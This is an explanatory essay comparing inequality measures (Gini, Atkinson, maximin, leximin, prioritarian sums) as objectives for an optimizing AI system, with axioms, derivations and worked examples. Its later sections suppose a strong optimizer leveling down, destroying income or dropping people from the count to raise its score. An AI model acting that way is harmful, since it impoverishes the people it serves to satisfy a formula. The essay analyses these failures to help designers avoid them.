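# Which inequality measure, if any, an optimizing AI system should be given

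## What it means to give an AI system a distributive goal

A distributive goal is a rule for ranking different ways of sharing something valuable, such as income or medical care, among a group of people. Governments use such rules loosely. A finance ministry may want a tax reform that helps poorer households without shrinking the economy too much, and officials decide case by case how much is too much. A software system that sets tax rates, allocates hospital beds or learns from the conflicting preferences of many users needs a more exact rule, because it has to rank the outcomes it can bring about and will act on the ranking its designers wrote down, even if they meant something else. Welfare economists and moral philosophers developed the usual candidates for that ranking, mostly to describe countries or to test moral principles.

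The question has some urgency in 2026 because politicians and companies are proposing ways to share the gains from AI. A June bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. The fund's dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. AI systems have also begun to help compare such schemes. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used an automated method with multiple AI agents to assess 24 labor, welfare and tax policies. It recommended a strategy built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and pays less as income rises.

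### From a list of amounts to a ranking

A *distribution* is a list of how much each person in a stated population has of some good. For example, the distribution of income among four people might be 10, 20, 30 and 100. This list gives their incomes but not their *welfare*, meaning how well their lives go. Income is one of many causes of welfare, so two people with incomes of 20 can fare very differently if one of them needs dialysis.

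*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) sets out the general form of the system's task. The system chooses a division of resources d = (d₁, …, dₙ) from a set S of feasible ones. A utility function converts each person's share into a benefit, uᵢ = Uᵢ(dᵢ), and a function W combines all the benefits into a single number. The system picks the d in S that maximizes W. In the paper's example of a bank, dᵢ is the loan that applicant i receives, and S reflects the bank's budget and tolerance for risk. Since a loan may do more for a poorer applicant, W can favor lending to that applicant even at a somewhat higher risk of default. A designer can train a model to predict repayment and maximize W afterwards, or include W in the training itself by subtracting λW from the usual error term. The number λ sets how much predictive accuracy the designer will give up for a better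 distribution.

W is a *social welfare function*, a formula that ranks whole distributions from worse to better, taking account of both amount and spread. An *inequality index* measures only the spread. It is usually 0 at perfect equality and ignores the total, so four people with 10 each get the same score as four people with 1,000 each. This helps a statistician compare a rich country with a poor one, but it is much more worrying in a goal, because the index doesn't penalize reducing inequality by making people poorer.

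How worrying a crude objective is depends on how hard the system searches. *Strong optimization* is a search over so many actions that it finds extreme ways of raising the objective, including ways its author did not foresee. In Chen and Hooker's notation, the person who writes the objective W probably pictures a small set of actions S, such as a few tax schedules or a few thousand loan decisions. Within that set, a crude formula may agree with the intention behind it about nearly everything. A stronger system searches a far larger S, which may contain actions that destroy income, change who is on the list, or change the recorded Uᵢ without changing anyone's life. If one of those actions has the highest W, the system takes it.

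### Four candidates

The *Gini coefficient* is the average absolute difference between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here xᵢ is person i's amount, n is the number of people and μ is the mean, which is 40 in the example. The six pairs differ by 10, 20, 90, 10, 80 and 70, which add up to 280. The formula includes each pair twice and also pairs each person with themselves, so the average difference is 560/16 = 35. Dividing by twice the mean gives G = 35/80 = 0.4375.

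The Gini coefficient, G, is an index. Multiplying the mean by 1 − G gives a welfare function, which equals 22.5 for these four people. Ranking them from poorest to richest, multiplying their amounts by 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 respectively, and adding the results gives the same value. Any weighted sum of this sort, with larger weights on lower ranks, is a *generalized Gini welfare function*.

The *Atkinson index*, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, starts from a hypothetical: what amount, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution? That amount is the *equally distributed equivalent*, e, and the index is the fraction by which it falls short of the mean:

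A = 1 − e/μ, where e = [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

The parameter ε, *inequality aversion*, sets how fast the value of an extra unit falls as a person has more. At ε = 0 the distribution does not matter and e is just the mean. At ε = 1 the expression would require dividing by zero, so e takes its limiting value, the geometric mean, which is 27.8 for the four people and gives an index of 0.30. At ε = 2, e is the harmonic mean, 20.7, and the index is 0.48. A designer who picks ε = 2 is therefore committed to the view that it would be worth losing almost half of all income to divide the rest equally. As with the Gini coefficient, the designer can choose either the inequality index, A, or its corresponding welfare function, e, as the target.

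*Maximin* ranks distributions by the worst-off person alone:

W = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Its value here is 10. A refinement, *leximin*, breaks ties by looking at the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

A *prioritarian objective* is the sum of each person's welfare after a transformation that gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is:

W = Σᵢ g(wᵢ)

In this formula, wᵢ is welfare, and g always rises, but ever more slowly. If the four numbers are welfare levels and g is the square root, the sum is 3.16 + 4.47 + 5.48 + 10, or about 23.1. One more unit of welfare adds 0.15 to the sum if it goes to the person at 10, but 0.05 if it goes to the person at 100.

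If g is the logarithm, the prioritarian sum ranks distributions of a fixed population exactly as the geometric mean does, and the Atkinson formula at ε = 1 also uses the geometric mean. The prioritarian and Atkinson approaches differ in what the numbers represent. An economist may apply the Atkinson formula to incomes simply because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. A prioritarian makes that adjustment when converting income to welfare and then applies g to welfare, so the worse off get extra weight twice.

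### Disagreement over small changes

If a unit of income could go to anyone at the same cost, all of these welfare functions would rank giving it to the person with 10 highest. The mean would be the same whoever received it. The welfare functions rank the options differently when some people cost less to help than others, as is normal in medicine or schooling. Suppose the system can take only one of four actions.

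| Action | Result | Mean | Gini | Mean × (1 − Gini) | Geometric mean | Atkinson index (ε = 1) | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30, 100 | 40 | 0.438 | 22.50 | 27.8 | 0.304 | 20.7 | 10 |
| Add 2 to the poorest | 12, 20, 30, 100 | 40.5 | 0.423 | 23.38 | 29.1 | 0.281 | 22.6 | 12 |
| Add 3 to the second poorest | 10, 23, 30, 100 | 40.75 | 0.425 | 23.44 | 28.8 | 0.293 | 21.4 | 10 |
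| Add 12 to the richest | 10, 20, 30, 112 | 43 | 0.459 | 23.25 | 28.6 | 0.334 | 20.8 | 10 |
| Destroy 20 of the richest person's income | 10, 20, 30, 80 | 35 | 0.393 | 21.25 | 26.3 | 0.248 | 20.4 | 10 |

The mean ranks adding 12 to the richest person's income first. The Gini welfare function narrowly ranks the gift to the second poorest first, while the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all put the gift to the poorest first. A system told to minimize either the Gini or the Atkinson index would destroy 20 units of income and give nothing to anyone. That action leaves the Gini welfare function and both Atkinson equivalents lower than doing nothing would, so the choice between an index and its own welfare function matters more here than the choice among welfare functions.

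Implicit exchange rates explain the rest of the pattern. For very small gifts, one unit to the person with 10 counts for as much as 1.4 units to the person with 20 under the Gini welfare function, 2 units under the geometric mean and 4 under the harmonic mean. Under maximin, no amount given to the person with 20 counts for as much. For the person with 100, the first three rates are 7, 10 and 100. The Gini rates depend only on rank, so if the richest person had 1,000 instead of 100, the Gini rate would still be 7, but the geometric mean's would rise to 100 and the harmonic mean's to 10,000. Few people who ask for "less inequality" have a view about which of these rates they mean, but a system that maximizes one of the formulas will apply its rate in every decision.

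Three failures matter most once the search is strong. *Leveling down* reduces inequality by making better-off people worse off while benefiting no one, as the last action in the table does. *Neglect of the worst off* gives the poorest person nothing because gains to other people add up to more. For example, 3 units for the person with 20 outrank 2 units for the person with 10. *Changing the population* improves the score by adding or removing people. Removing the person with 10 lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.36 and doubles the minimum to 20, though nobody's income has changed.

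### Which good, which people, which formula

Besides choosing a formula, the designer of a distributive goal has to decide what to measure and whom to include. Either decision can matter as much as the choice between Gini and Atkinson.

The first choice is which good to measure. If welfare is the square root of income, the four people have welfare levels of about 3.2, 4.5, 5.5 and 10, and the Gini coefficient drops from 0.44 for income to 0.23 for welfare, with no change in anyone's circumstances. Chen and Hooker's bank example shows how this choice can interact with the formula. In one version, an applicant's benefit is the size of the loan times the predicted probability of repayment. If the bank maximizes the sum of benefits, it lends to the safest applicants. Under maximin, more money goes to risky applicants, because they need larger loans to reach the same measured benefit.

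Proposals for sharing the gains from AI also differ over which good to distribute. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most human work), compare four: a cash income for everyone, free public services, personal holdings of capital, and a state-owned fund that pays dividends. In their account, the main dispute is over how much control people should have over the capital that produces the income. Someone living on a government payment and someone living on voting shares may have the same income this year, but they are not equally secure if the government changes its policy. A system that equalizes annual income would still treat them as equals. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay that shares its title with the DeepMind paper, judge eleven policies by their effect on agency and democratic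 empowerment as well as on welfare. All four formulas need a unit, and it is hard to say what the unit of agency would be.

Proposals also differ in which people they count. Sanders's dividend would go to everyone in America. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes proposals it describes as early and exploratory. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes its plan for a public wealth fund that would provide for "every citizen", including people with no investments. A resident without citizenship would therefore be covered by Sanders's dividend but not by OpenAI's fund. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make "direct distributions to specific populations", which leaves open who would receive them. Chen and Hooker note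 that a loan decision might also affect the bank's stockholders and the wider community, but they count only the applicants for simplicity. That is reasonable in a worked example, but a deployed system that did the same would give no weight to anyone else's losses.

Giving everyone an equal payment still involves a choice of formula. If each of the four people receives 10 units, the gaps between them stay the same, but the mean rises to 50 and the Gini coefficient falls to 0.35. If the same 40 units go to the three poorest instead, so that each ends up with 33.3, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.25. Every welfare function above except the mean ranks the second plan higher, provided that finding the three poorest costs nothing and nobody earns less in order to qualify.

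Operations researchers have been solving smaller versions of this problem for years, and they use different formulas for different jobs. Chen and Hooker's survey includes models that allocate telecommunication bandwidth by maximin and a model of food-bank deliveries that combines the Gini coefficient with the amount of food delivered. Including the amount matters because, on the Gini coefficient alone, a truck that leaves one crate at every agency and takes the rest back to the warehouse gets a perfect score.

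## What the axioms establish about each measure

The food-bank truck gets its perfect score because the Gini coefficient is 0 whenever everyone has the same amount, however small. Welfare economists state properties like this one as axioms, which are short conditions on how a formula ranks distributions, and then prove which formulas satisfy them. An axiom is usually easier to judge than a formula. A designer with no opinion about the right value of ε may still be sure that a gain for everyone is an improvement, and a theorem can show that only one formula fits a few such opinions, or that none does.

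| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Only the amounts matter, not who has them | (100, 30, 20, 10) is exactly as good as (10, 20, 30, 100) |
| Weak Pareto | A gain for everyone is an improvement | (11, 21, 31, 101) is better than (10, 20, 30, 100) |
| Strong Pareto | A gain for someone with a loss for nobody is an improvement | (10, 20, 30, 101) is better than (10, 20, 30, 100) |
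| Pigou–Dalton | Moving an amount from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, is an improvement | (15, 20, 30, 95) is better than (10, 20, 30, 100) |
| Transfer sensitivity | A transfer across a given gap does more good lower in the distribution | (12, 18, 30, 100) is better than (10, 22, 28, 100) |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying all amounts by the same number never changes a ranking | If (12, 18) is better than (10, 25), then (24, 36) is better than (20, 50) |
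| Translation invariance | Adding the same number to all amounts never changes a ranking | If (12, 18) is better than (10, 25), then (112, 118) is better than (110, 125) |
| Separability | People whom the choice leaves unaffected have no influence on the ranking | If (22, 30, 100, 100) is better than (20, 34, 100, 100), then (22, 30, 10, 10) is better than (20, 34, 10, 10) |
| Continuity | A small enough change never reverses a strict ranking | If (10, 90) is better than (10, 11), it is also better than (10 + t, 11) for some small t above 0 |
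| Hammond equity | A gain for the worse off of two people is never a change for the worse, whatever the better off loses, if their order stays the same | (11, 20, 30, 31) is at least as good as (10, 20, 30, 100) |

All the candidates satisfy anonymity. The next table covers the other axioms, for positive amounts and ε above 0. (Replication invariance matters only when the number of people can change.)

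| Measure | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto | Pigou–Dalton | Transfer sensitivity | Scale invariance | Translation invariance | Separability | Continuity | Hammond equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, minimized | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Atkinson index, minimized | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
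| Equally distributed equivalent | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Maximin | yes | no | weak form | weak form | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Prioritarian sum | yes | yes | yes | depends on g | depends on g | depends on g | yes | yes | no |

No inequality index can satisfy even weak Pareto, because every index stays at 0 when people who are already equal all gain the same amount. Inequality indices are designed to measure how a total is distributed, regardless of its size.

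The "weak form" entries for maximin reflect a choice of definition. If 5 units move from the person with 100 to the person with 30, the minimum is still 10, so maximin ranks the two distributions as equal. Chen and Hooker (2021) count this as satisfying Pigou–Dalton in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, because they require only that such a transfer never make things worse.

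Subramanian (2004), in *Indicators of Inequality and Poverty*, rates the Gini coefficient the easiest to interpret of three common indices, but it fails three of the tests in that survey. It fails transfer sensitivity because the distributions (12, 18, 30, 100) and (10, 22, 28, 100) have the same Gini coefficient, although the first results from a transfer to the poorest person. It also fails subgroup consistency, which requires that overall inequality never fall when inequality rises within one group and all else stays equal. Finally, it fails decomposability, which requires that an index split into a within-group part and a between-group part.

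### The welfare judgment inside an index

The British economist Hugh Dalton, in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), thought economists should object to unequal incomes because of the lost welfare, just as a farmer objects to uneven rain because of the lost crop. He assumed that people's welfare can be added up, that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and that each extra unit of income adds less welfare than the one before. He measured inequality as the total welfare that an equal division would produce, divided by the total that people actually have.

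Any number this method gives depends on the assumed link between income and welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, so that an income of 1 gives zero welfare, the ratio for the four people with 10, 20, 30 and 100 is log 40 / log 27.8, or 1.11. If an income of 5 gives zero welfare instead, the ratio is 1.21, even though no one's income has changed.

*On the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 1970) measures the loss from inequality in income rather than welfare. It uses the equally distributed equivalent income, which does not change when the welfare scale gets a new zero or unit. (Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after his own paper was accepted, according to Aaberge et al. (2017).) At ε = 1, Atkinson's index is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. Dalton had considered the ratio of these two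 means fifty years earlier and dismissed it as a "distinct, and inferior, measure" because it is scale invariant, meaning that it stays the same when all incomes grow in proportion. Scale invariance is now a standard requirement for an index, but Dalton believed that proportional growth reduces inequality.

Atkinson also showed how much of the disagreement between indices comes from value judgments. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on. If two distributions have the same mean and their Lorenz curves do not cross, they are ranked the same way by the sum of any increasing function of income that flattens as income rises. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the function. For example, (10, 27, 27, 96) and (12, 18, 30, 100) both have a mean of 40. At ε = 1 the Atkinson index is 0.277 for the first and 0.291 for the second.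 At ε = 2 the order reverses, with 0.458 for the first and 0.451 for the second. The Gini coefficients are 0.403 and 0.431, so anyone who uses the Gini here accepts the same ranking as ε = 1, probably without noticing the value judgment involved.

Amartya Sen objected to this approach because, as Subramanian reports, he thought an inequality index should measure inequality rather than the welfare lost through it. His objection seems right for a statistic but is less persuasive for an objective. An objective has to include a value judgment somewhere, and an explicit ε at least lets other people see it.

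### Deriving the Atkinson family

Atkinson's formula looks like one choice among many, but a short list of axioms leads to it. Separability does most of the work. For three or more people, separability, continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto together force the ranking to take the form of a sum:

W = Σᵢ g(xᵢ)

The function g is the same for everyone and always rises. Gérard Debreu published the underlying theorem in 1960.

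Now add scale invariance. The exchange rate between a person with x and a person with y is g′(x)/g′(y), where g′ is the value of a small extra amount. If rankings are to survive a doubling of all incomes, this rate has to be the same at 2x and 2y as at x and y. Doubling someone's income must therefore divide g′ by the same factor whether that person is rich or poor, and the same goes for tripling and every other multiple. Only power functions behave this way:

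g′(x) = x^(−ε)

The value of an extra unit at income x is x^(−ε), so doubling an income divides that value by 2^ε. Integrating x^(−ε) gives g(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log x at ε = 1. Pigou–Dalton requires ε > 0. The equally distributed equivalent is the income e that solves n·g(e) = Σᵢ g(xᵢ).

With translation invariance in place of scale invariance, the same argument gives g′(x) = e^(−κx), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and κ is a positive constant. Economists call this the Kolm family. It gives equal absolute gaps equal weight, so the gap between 10 and 20 matters as much as one between 1,010 and 1,020. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) presents a learning algorithm that can maximize a power mean (Atkinson's equivalent, with optional weights on individuals), a Kolm function or a generalized Gini function. Its examples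 include assigning ranger patrols to zones of a park and health workers' visits to patients.

If scale and translation invariance are both required, g must have a constant slope, which makes the welfare function a plain sum that ignores distribution. A designer who wants both invariances and also cares about distribution must therefore give up one of the other axioms. Leximin violates continuity, and the Gini welfare function violates separability.

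### Rank weights in the Gini

For any two amounts, |x − y| = x + y − 2·min(x, y). Substituting this into the definition of the Gini coefficient and simplifying gives:

μ(1 − G) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ min(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The Gini welfare function is thus the average income of the poorer person in a random pair, where the same person may be drawn twice. With four people there are 16 ordered pairs. The poorest person has the lower income in all seven pairs that include them, the second poorest in five pairs, the third in three, and the richest only when paired with themselves. Dividing these counts by 16 gives the weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

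A Gini objective protects the very poor much less than its reputation as a measure of inequality suggests. In a population of n, it gives the person at rank k from the bottom a weight of (2(n − k) + 1)/n². In a large population, this is close to 2/n for the poorest person and 1/n for the median person, so an extra dollar for the poorest person counts only about twice as much as one for the median person, however destitute the poorest person is. Under Atkinson's formula with ε = 1, the ratio would be 100 if the poorest person had a hundredth of the median income.

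*Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981) extends the idea to other sets of rank weights. Drawing three people at random instead of two, for instance, gives weights of 37/64, 19/64, 7/64 and 1/64 and lowers the value for the four people from 22.5 to 16.6. As the number of people drawn increases, the function approaches maximin. *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements* (Creedy and Subramanian) starts from weights in inverse order of rank (4, 3, 2 and 1 for four people) and replaces them with number sequences such as Fibonacci's. The standard Gini weights are as much a choice as ε.

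Rank weights violate separability because a person's rank depends on everyone else's income. Suppose a system can either add 2 to the income of someone with 20 or add 4 to the income of someone with 30. If the other two people have 100 each, the Gini welfare function ranks the gift of 4 higher, at 44.4 against 44.0. If they have 10 each, it ranks the gift of 2 higher, at 13.5 against 13.4. Neither gift affects those two people, yet the system needs their incomes to decide. With a separable objective, a designer can safely leave out anyone the decision does not affect.

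### How Hammond equity leads to leximin

Hammond equity concerns only two people at a time, which makes it sound weaker than it is. Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies it together with anonymity and strong Pareto. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe 2013) starts from this result.

Hammond equity and the Pareto principle together imply that (11, 12, 13, 14) is better than (10, 20, 30, 100), even though its total is 50 rather than 160. By Hammond equity, it is no worse to raise the poorest person from 10 to 10.2 while cutting the richest from 100 to 10.9. The same holds for then raising the poorest to 10.4 while cutting the person with 30 to 10.9, and for raising the poorest to 10.6 while cutting the person with 20 to 10.9. The result is (10.6, 10.9, 10.9, 10.9). Everyone gains by moving from there to (11, 12, 13, 14), which is an improvement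 by the Pareto principle.

The same construction works for any number of people whenever one distribution has a higher minimum than the other. Anonymity covers the cases where different people are at the bottom in the two distributions. If the minimums are equal, the argument applies to the next rank up, where it needs strong Pareto because the person at the bottom gains nothing. A designer who accepts that one person's small gain can outweigh one other person's large loss must therefore accept the same verdict when a million people lose.

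Leximin also violates continuity. It ranks (10, 90) above (10, 11), but it ranks (10 + t, 11) above (10, 90) for every t above 0, so a rounding error in the lowest amount can decide the outcome. Designers who insist on continuity can weaken strong Pareto to weak Pareto, and Bosmans and Ooghe prove that the axioms then lead to maximin. Their proof needs Hammond equity only for cases where one person is worst off and everyone else is equally well off.

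Hammond equity is restricted because the ordinary version can conflict with standard measures of inequality. It ranks (11, 11, 1,000, 1,000) at least as high as (10, 100, 1,000, 1,000), although the first distribution has a higher Gini coefficient (0.49) than the second (0.46). Someone who cares about equality can therefore consistently reject Hammond equity, since it may favor a distribution that helps one person slightly but leaves two people far behind the rest.

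### The prioritarian sum and its overlap with Atkinson

A designer who finds Hammond equity too extreme can assume Pigou–Dalton instead and keep separability. As in the derivation of the Atkinson family, separability, continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto give a sum Σᵢ g(wᵢ), this time of welfare. Suppose a is worse off than b and a small amount of welfare δ moves from b to a. Pigou–Dalton requires the sum to rise:

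g(a + δ) − g(a) > g(b) − g(b − δ)

The slope of g must therefore fall as welfare rises, and a sum with such a g is a prioritarian objective.

If g is a power function, the objective is the sum of x^(1−ε)/(1−ε) over people, where x is welfare instead of income. For a fixed population, Atkinson's equivalent e rises exactly when this sum rises, because n·g(e) = Σᵢ g(xᵢ) and g is increasing, so maximizing one maximizes the other for any ε. Operations researchers call this sum alpha fairness and write α for ε. It is the plain sum of welfare at α = 0 and approaches maximin as α goes to infinity, but Chen and Hooker note that it is unclear how to interpret α in practice.

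An Atkinson objective can still differ from a power-form prioritarian one in whether it uses the index or e, or in whether it applies to income or welfare. If everyone's welfare is the square root of their income, and g is also the square root, the prioritarian sum is a sum of fourth roots of income, which ranks distributions the same way as Atkinson's formula at ε = 0.75.

No single ε works when people get different amounts of welfare from the same income. Suppose two people have the same income, but one is ill and gets half as much welfare from any given amount. Atkinson's formula gives them equal weight. A prioritarian system with the square root as g gives an extra unit of income 1.4 times as much weight if it goes to the healthy person, because that person gets more welfare from it. With the logarithm the two weights are equal, and with g(w) = −1/w the ill person's weight is twice the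 healthy person's. A designer who chose a mild g to help the worse off could therefore move money away from ill people.

### What each formula needs from the data

Some formulas require comparisons that cannot be made with the available numbers. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, examined what follows from different assumptions about which comparisons between people make sense. Throughout, they assumed strong Pareto, anonymity, and that the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two options.

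If a planner can compare gains but not levels ("this helps Ann more than it hurts Bob"), the only ranking left is the plain sum of welfare, which John Harsanyi also reached by considering choices under risk. If the planner can compare levels but not gains ("Ann is worse off than Bob"), adding separability leaves leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, and leximax, which gives it to the best off. Leximax has to be ruled out separately to leave only leximin. If the planner can't compare people's welfare in either way, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and the ranking has to follow one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants. This should concern anyone who plans to combine users' ratings without a view on whether one user's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's.

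D'Aspremont and Gevers left open what happens when both levels and gains are comparable but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, with separability, essentially only the sum and leximin remain. Prioritarian sums are excluded because they need a meaningful zero. With the square root as g, for example, welfare levels of (4, 5) rank above (1, 9), because the square roots add up to 4.24 rather than 4. If the zero moves so that everyone's number is 100 higher, the ranking reverses and (101, 109) ranks above (104, 105), even though the lives are the same. The Gini welfare function ranks (4, 5) above (1, 9) on both scales, which is an advantage when nobody can say what zero welfare means.

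Income has a natural zero, but losses can make it negative, and debts can do the same to wealth. For wealth of −50, 10, 20 and 60, the Gini coefficient is 2.1, far above its supposed maximum of 1, though the Gini welfare function still works and equals −11.25. Atkinson's formula generally has no sensible value for negative amounts. At ε = 1 or higher, one person with nothing makes the equally distributed equivalent 0, however much the others have. Pardeshi and colleagues face this problem whenever there are fewer resources than people, because everyone who misses out gets a utility of zero. They therefore apply the formula to each person's expected utility before the allocation.

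Adding a constant to every benefit removes the negative numbers, but the choice of constant can change the ranking. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) uses inequality indices to compare classifiers, which are models that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "reject". The indices need benefits that are never negative and not all zero, so the paper adds 1 to each benefit. This gives a wrongly rejected person 0, a correctly classified person 1 and a wrongly accepted person 2. On one of the indices (half the variance divided by the squared mean), a classifier whose only errors are 3 wrongful rejections among 20 people scores 0.088, which is worse than the 0.062 for one whose only errors are 7 wrongful acceptances. If the paper had added 2 instead of 1, the scores would be 0.019 and 0.021, and the classifier with 3 wrongful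 rejections would rank as fairer.

Data errors also affect some formulas more than others. If the poorest of the four people had 0.1 instead of 10, a mistake of 0.01 in that record would change the geometric mean by about 0.2 but the Gini welfare function by only 0.004. An objective that gives great weight to the very poor therefore depends heavily on their records, which are often the least reliable.

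### Choosing among the axioms

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, write that the theory can often show which value judgments are compatible, but can hardly settle a conflict between rational people who hold different ones. Even the mildest axioms have critics.

Berg and Piacquadio (2022) argue in *Fairness and Paretian Social Welfare Functions* that anonymity rules out most reasons for treating people differently, such as effort or need. They cite a survey by Saez and Stantcheva about two families who each have $35,000 after tax. One earned $50,000 and paid $15,000, while the other earned $40,000 and paid $5,000. Respondents overwhelmingly thought the first family deserved a tax break more. Berg and Piacquadio keep strong Pareto and the sum but let g differ from person to person, depending on what each person fairly deserves. In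 their simulation of the American economy, the recommended marginal tax rates under the utilitarian sum are more than 60%. The rates are about 20 percentage points lower if people largely deserve their income opportunities and there is little concern for progressivity.

Critics of Pigou–Dalton point out that a transfer narrows the gap between two people but can widen others. Moving 5 units from the person with 100 to the person with 20 leaves the person with 10 further behind the recipient. Chateauneuf and Moyes, whose proposal Chen and Hooker discuss, would require approval only for transfers that take equally from everyone at or above some rank and give equally to everyone at or below a lower rank.

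Sen also questioned whether a ranking should be complete. Subramanian notes that Sen repeatedly argued that forcing a comparison between incomparable things is not necessarily a virtue. Anonymity, strong Pareto and Pigou–Dalton on their own do not rank (10, 27, 27, 96) against (12, 18, 30, 100). If a system has to choose between them, its designer must supply a value of ε, a set of rank weights or some other rule.

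## What each objective chooses when it is maximized fully

A strong optimizer will apply whatever rule the designer gives it to outcomes the designer never imagined. Suppose a system controls the incomes of the four people with 10, 20, 30 and 100. It can destroy any amount of anyone's income, and sometimes it can also move income between people. The incomes it leaves them with depend on the formula.

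### Minimizing an index

The Gini and Atkinson indices are both 0 at perfect equality, so a system that can only destroy income gets a perfect score whether it cuts everyone's income to 10 or to 1. If it could transfer income without loss, giving everyone 40 would score no better. Because all three outcomes score the same, the result may depend on which one the search finds first or which takes the least effort. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving everyone with 1 would be an improvement in any respect, but few people who ask for less inequality mean that.

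An index does no harm of this kind if the system can't change the total. If the system has 160 units to divide among the same four people, and none are lost in moving them, both indices, both welfare functions and maximin lead it to give each person 40. In *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) recommend pure fairness measures only where equity is the sole concern, and consider them unsuitable for mortgage lending, where the total benefit matters too.

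### Caps and penalties

A designer who sees this danger might maximize total income and use the index as a limit. Suppose transfers are impossible and the Gini coefficient may not exceed 0.25. For four people in order of income, that limit simplifies to:

x₄ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂

The richest person may therefore have at most 2 × 10 + 20 = 40. The system destroys the other 60, which reduces total income from 160 to 100 and helps no one. Chen and Hooker object that a constraint on inequity offers no principled way to trade it off against efficiency. The example supports their objection, because if the richest person had started with a million, the system would still have destroyed all but 40 of it.

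Another common device is a penalty, as in mean × (1 − λG). At λ = 1 this is the Gini welfare function, which gives everyone a positive weight. For other values, the weight on the richest of n people is:

[n − λ(n − 1)] / n²

Once λ exceeds n/(n − 1), or 4/3 for four people, the system can raise its score by destroying some of the richest person's income. At λ = 1.5, it cuts that income from 100 to 30, which equals the next person's. Above λ = 2, it cuts the top two people to 20, and above λ = 4, it cuts everyone to 10. In general, the system cuts the richest share q of the population down to the next person's income once λ exceeds 1/(1 − q). In a large population, any λ above 1.25 does this to the richest fifth.

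Two published models that Chen and Hooker describe stay within this limit. The food-bank model multiplies total benefit by 1 − G, so its λ is 1, and a model for siting disaster shelters works out to a λ of at most 0.5. Subtracting a multiple of G from the total is riskier because G has no unit. With incomes in dollars, "total minus 400G" rises from −15 to 0 when the system cuts the richest person's income from 100 to 40. With the same incomes in cents, the same cut lowers the score from 15,825 to 9,900.

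### Transfers that leak

Most real systems can move income from one person to another but lose some of it on the way. The economist Arthur Okun compared this to carrying money in a leaky bucket and asked readers how much leakage they would accept. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, explain how to turn an answer into a value of ε. For a small transfer from someone with income R to someone with income P, the largest acceptable leak b satisfies:

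(R/P)^ε = 1/(1 − b)

If the giver is ten times as rich as the receiver, the acceptable leak is 68% at ε = 0.5, 90% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 2.

Suppose now that the system can destroy income or transfer it, and that 90% of every transfer leaks away.

| Objective | Final distribution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10, 20, 30, 100 | 160 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 10, 20, 30, 100 | 160 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 0.5 or 1 | 10, 20, 30, 100 | 160 |
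| Total, with the Gini capped at 0.25 | 15, 20, 30, 50 | 115 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 2 | 15.2, 20, 30, 48.0 | 113.2 |
| Mean × (1 − 1.5 × Gini) | 17, 20, 30, 30 | 97 |
| Maximin | 19.2 each | 76.9 |
| Gini or Atkinson index, minimized | Any equal amount up to 19.2 | 76.9 or less |

Maximin gives the poorest person 9.2 more and takes 92.3 from the other three, including a little from the person who had only 20. More than half of all income disappears, though this is not leveling down, since the poorest person benefits. The Gini welfare function makes no transfer, because it counts a unit for the poorest person only seven times as much as a unit for the richest, which is too little to make up for losing nine tenths of each transfer.

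### The price of harming the worst off

The same formulas also set a price for making the poorest person poorer. Suppose someone falls from 10 to 5. Under an Atkinson objective, or a prioritarian one with a power function as g, the gain that others need to make up for this depends heavily on ε:

- At ε = 0.5, one person's rise from 100 to about 119 is enough, because √10 − √5 and √119.4 − √100 are both 0.93.
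- At ε = 1, one person has to rise from 100 to 200. The logarithm responds only to ratios, so doubling one income offsets halving another.
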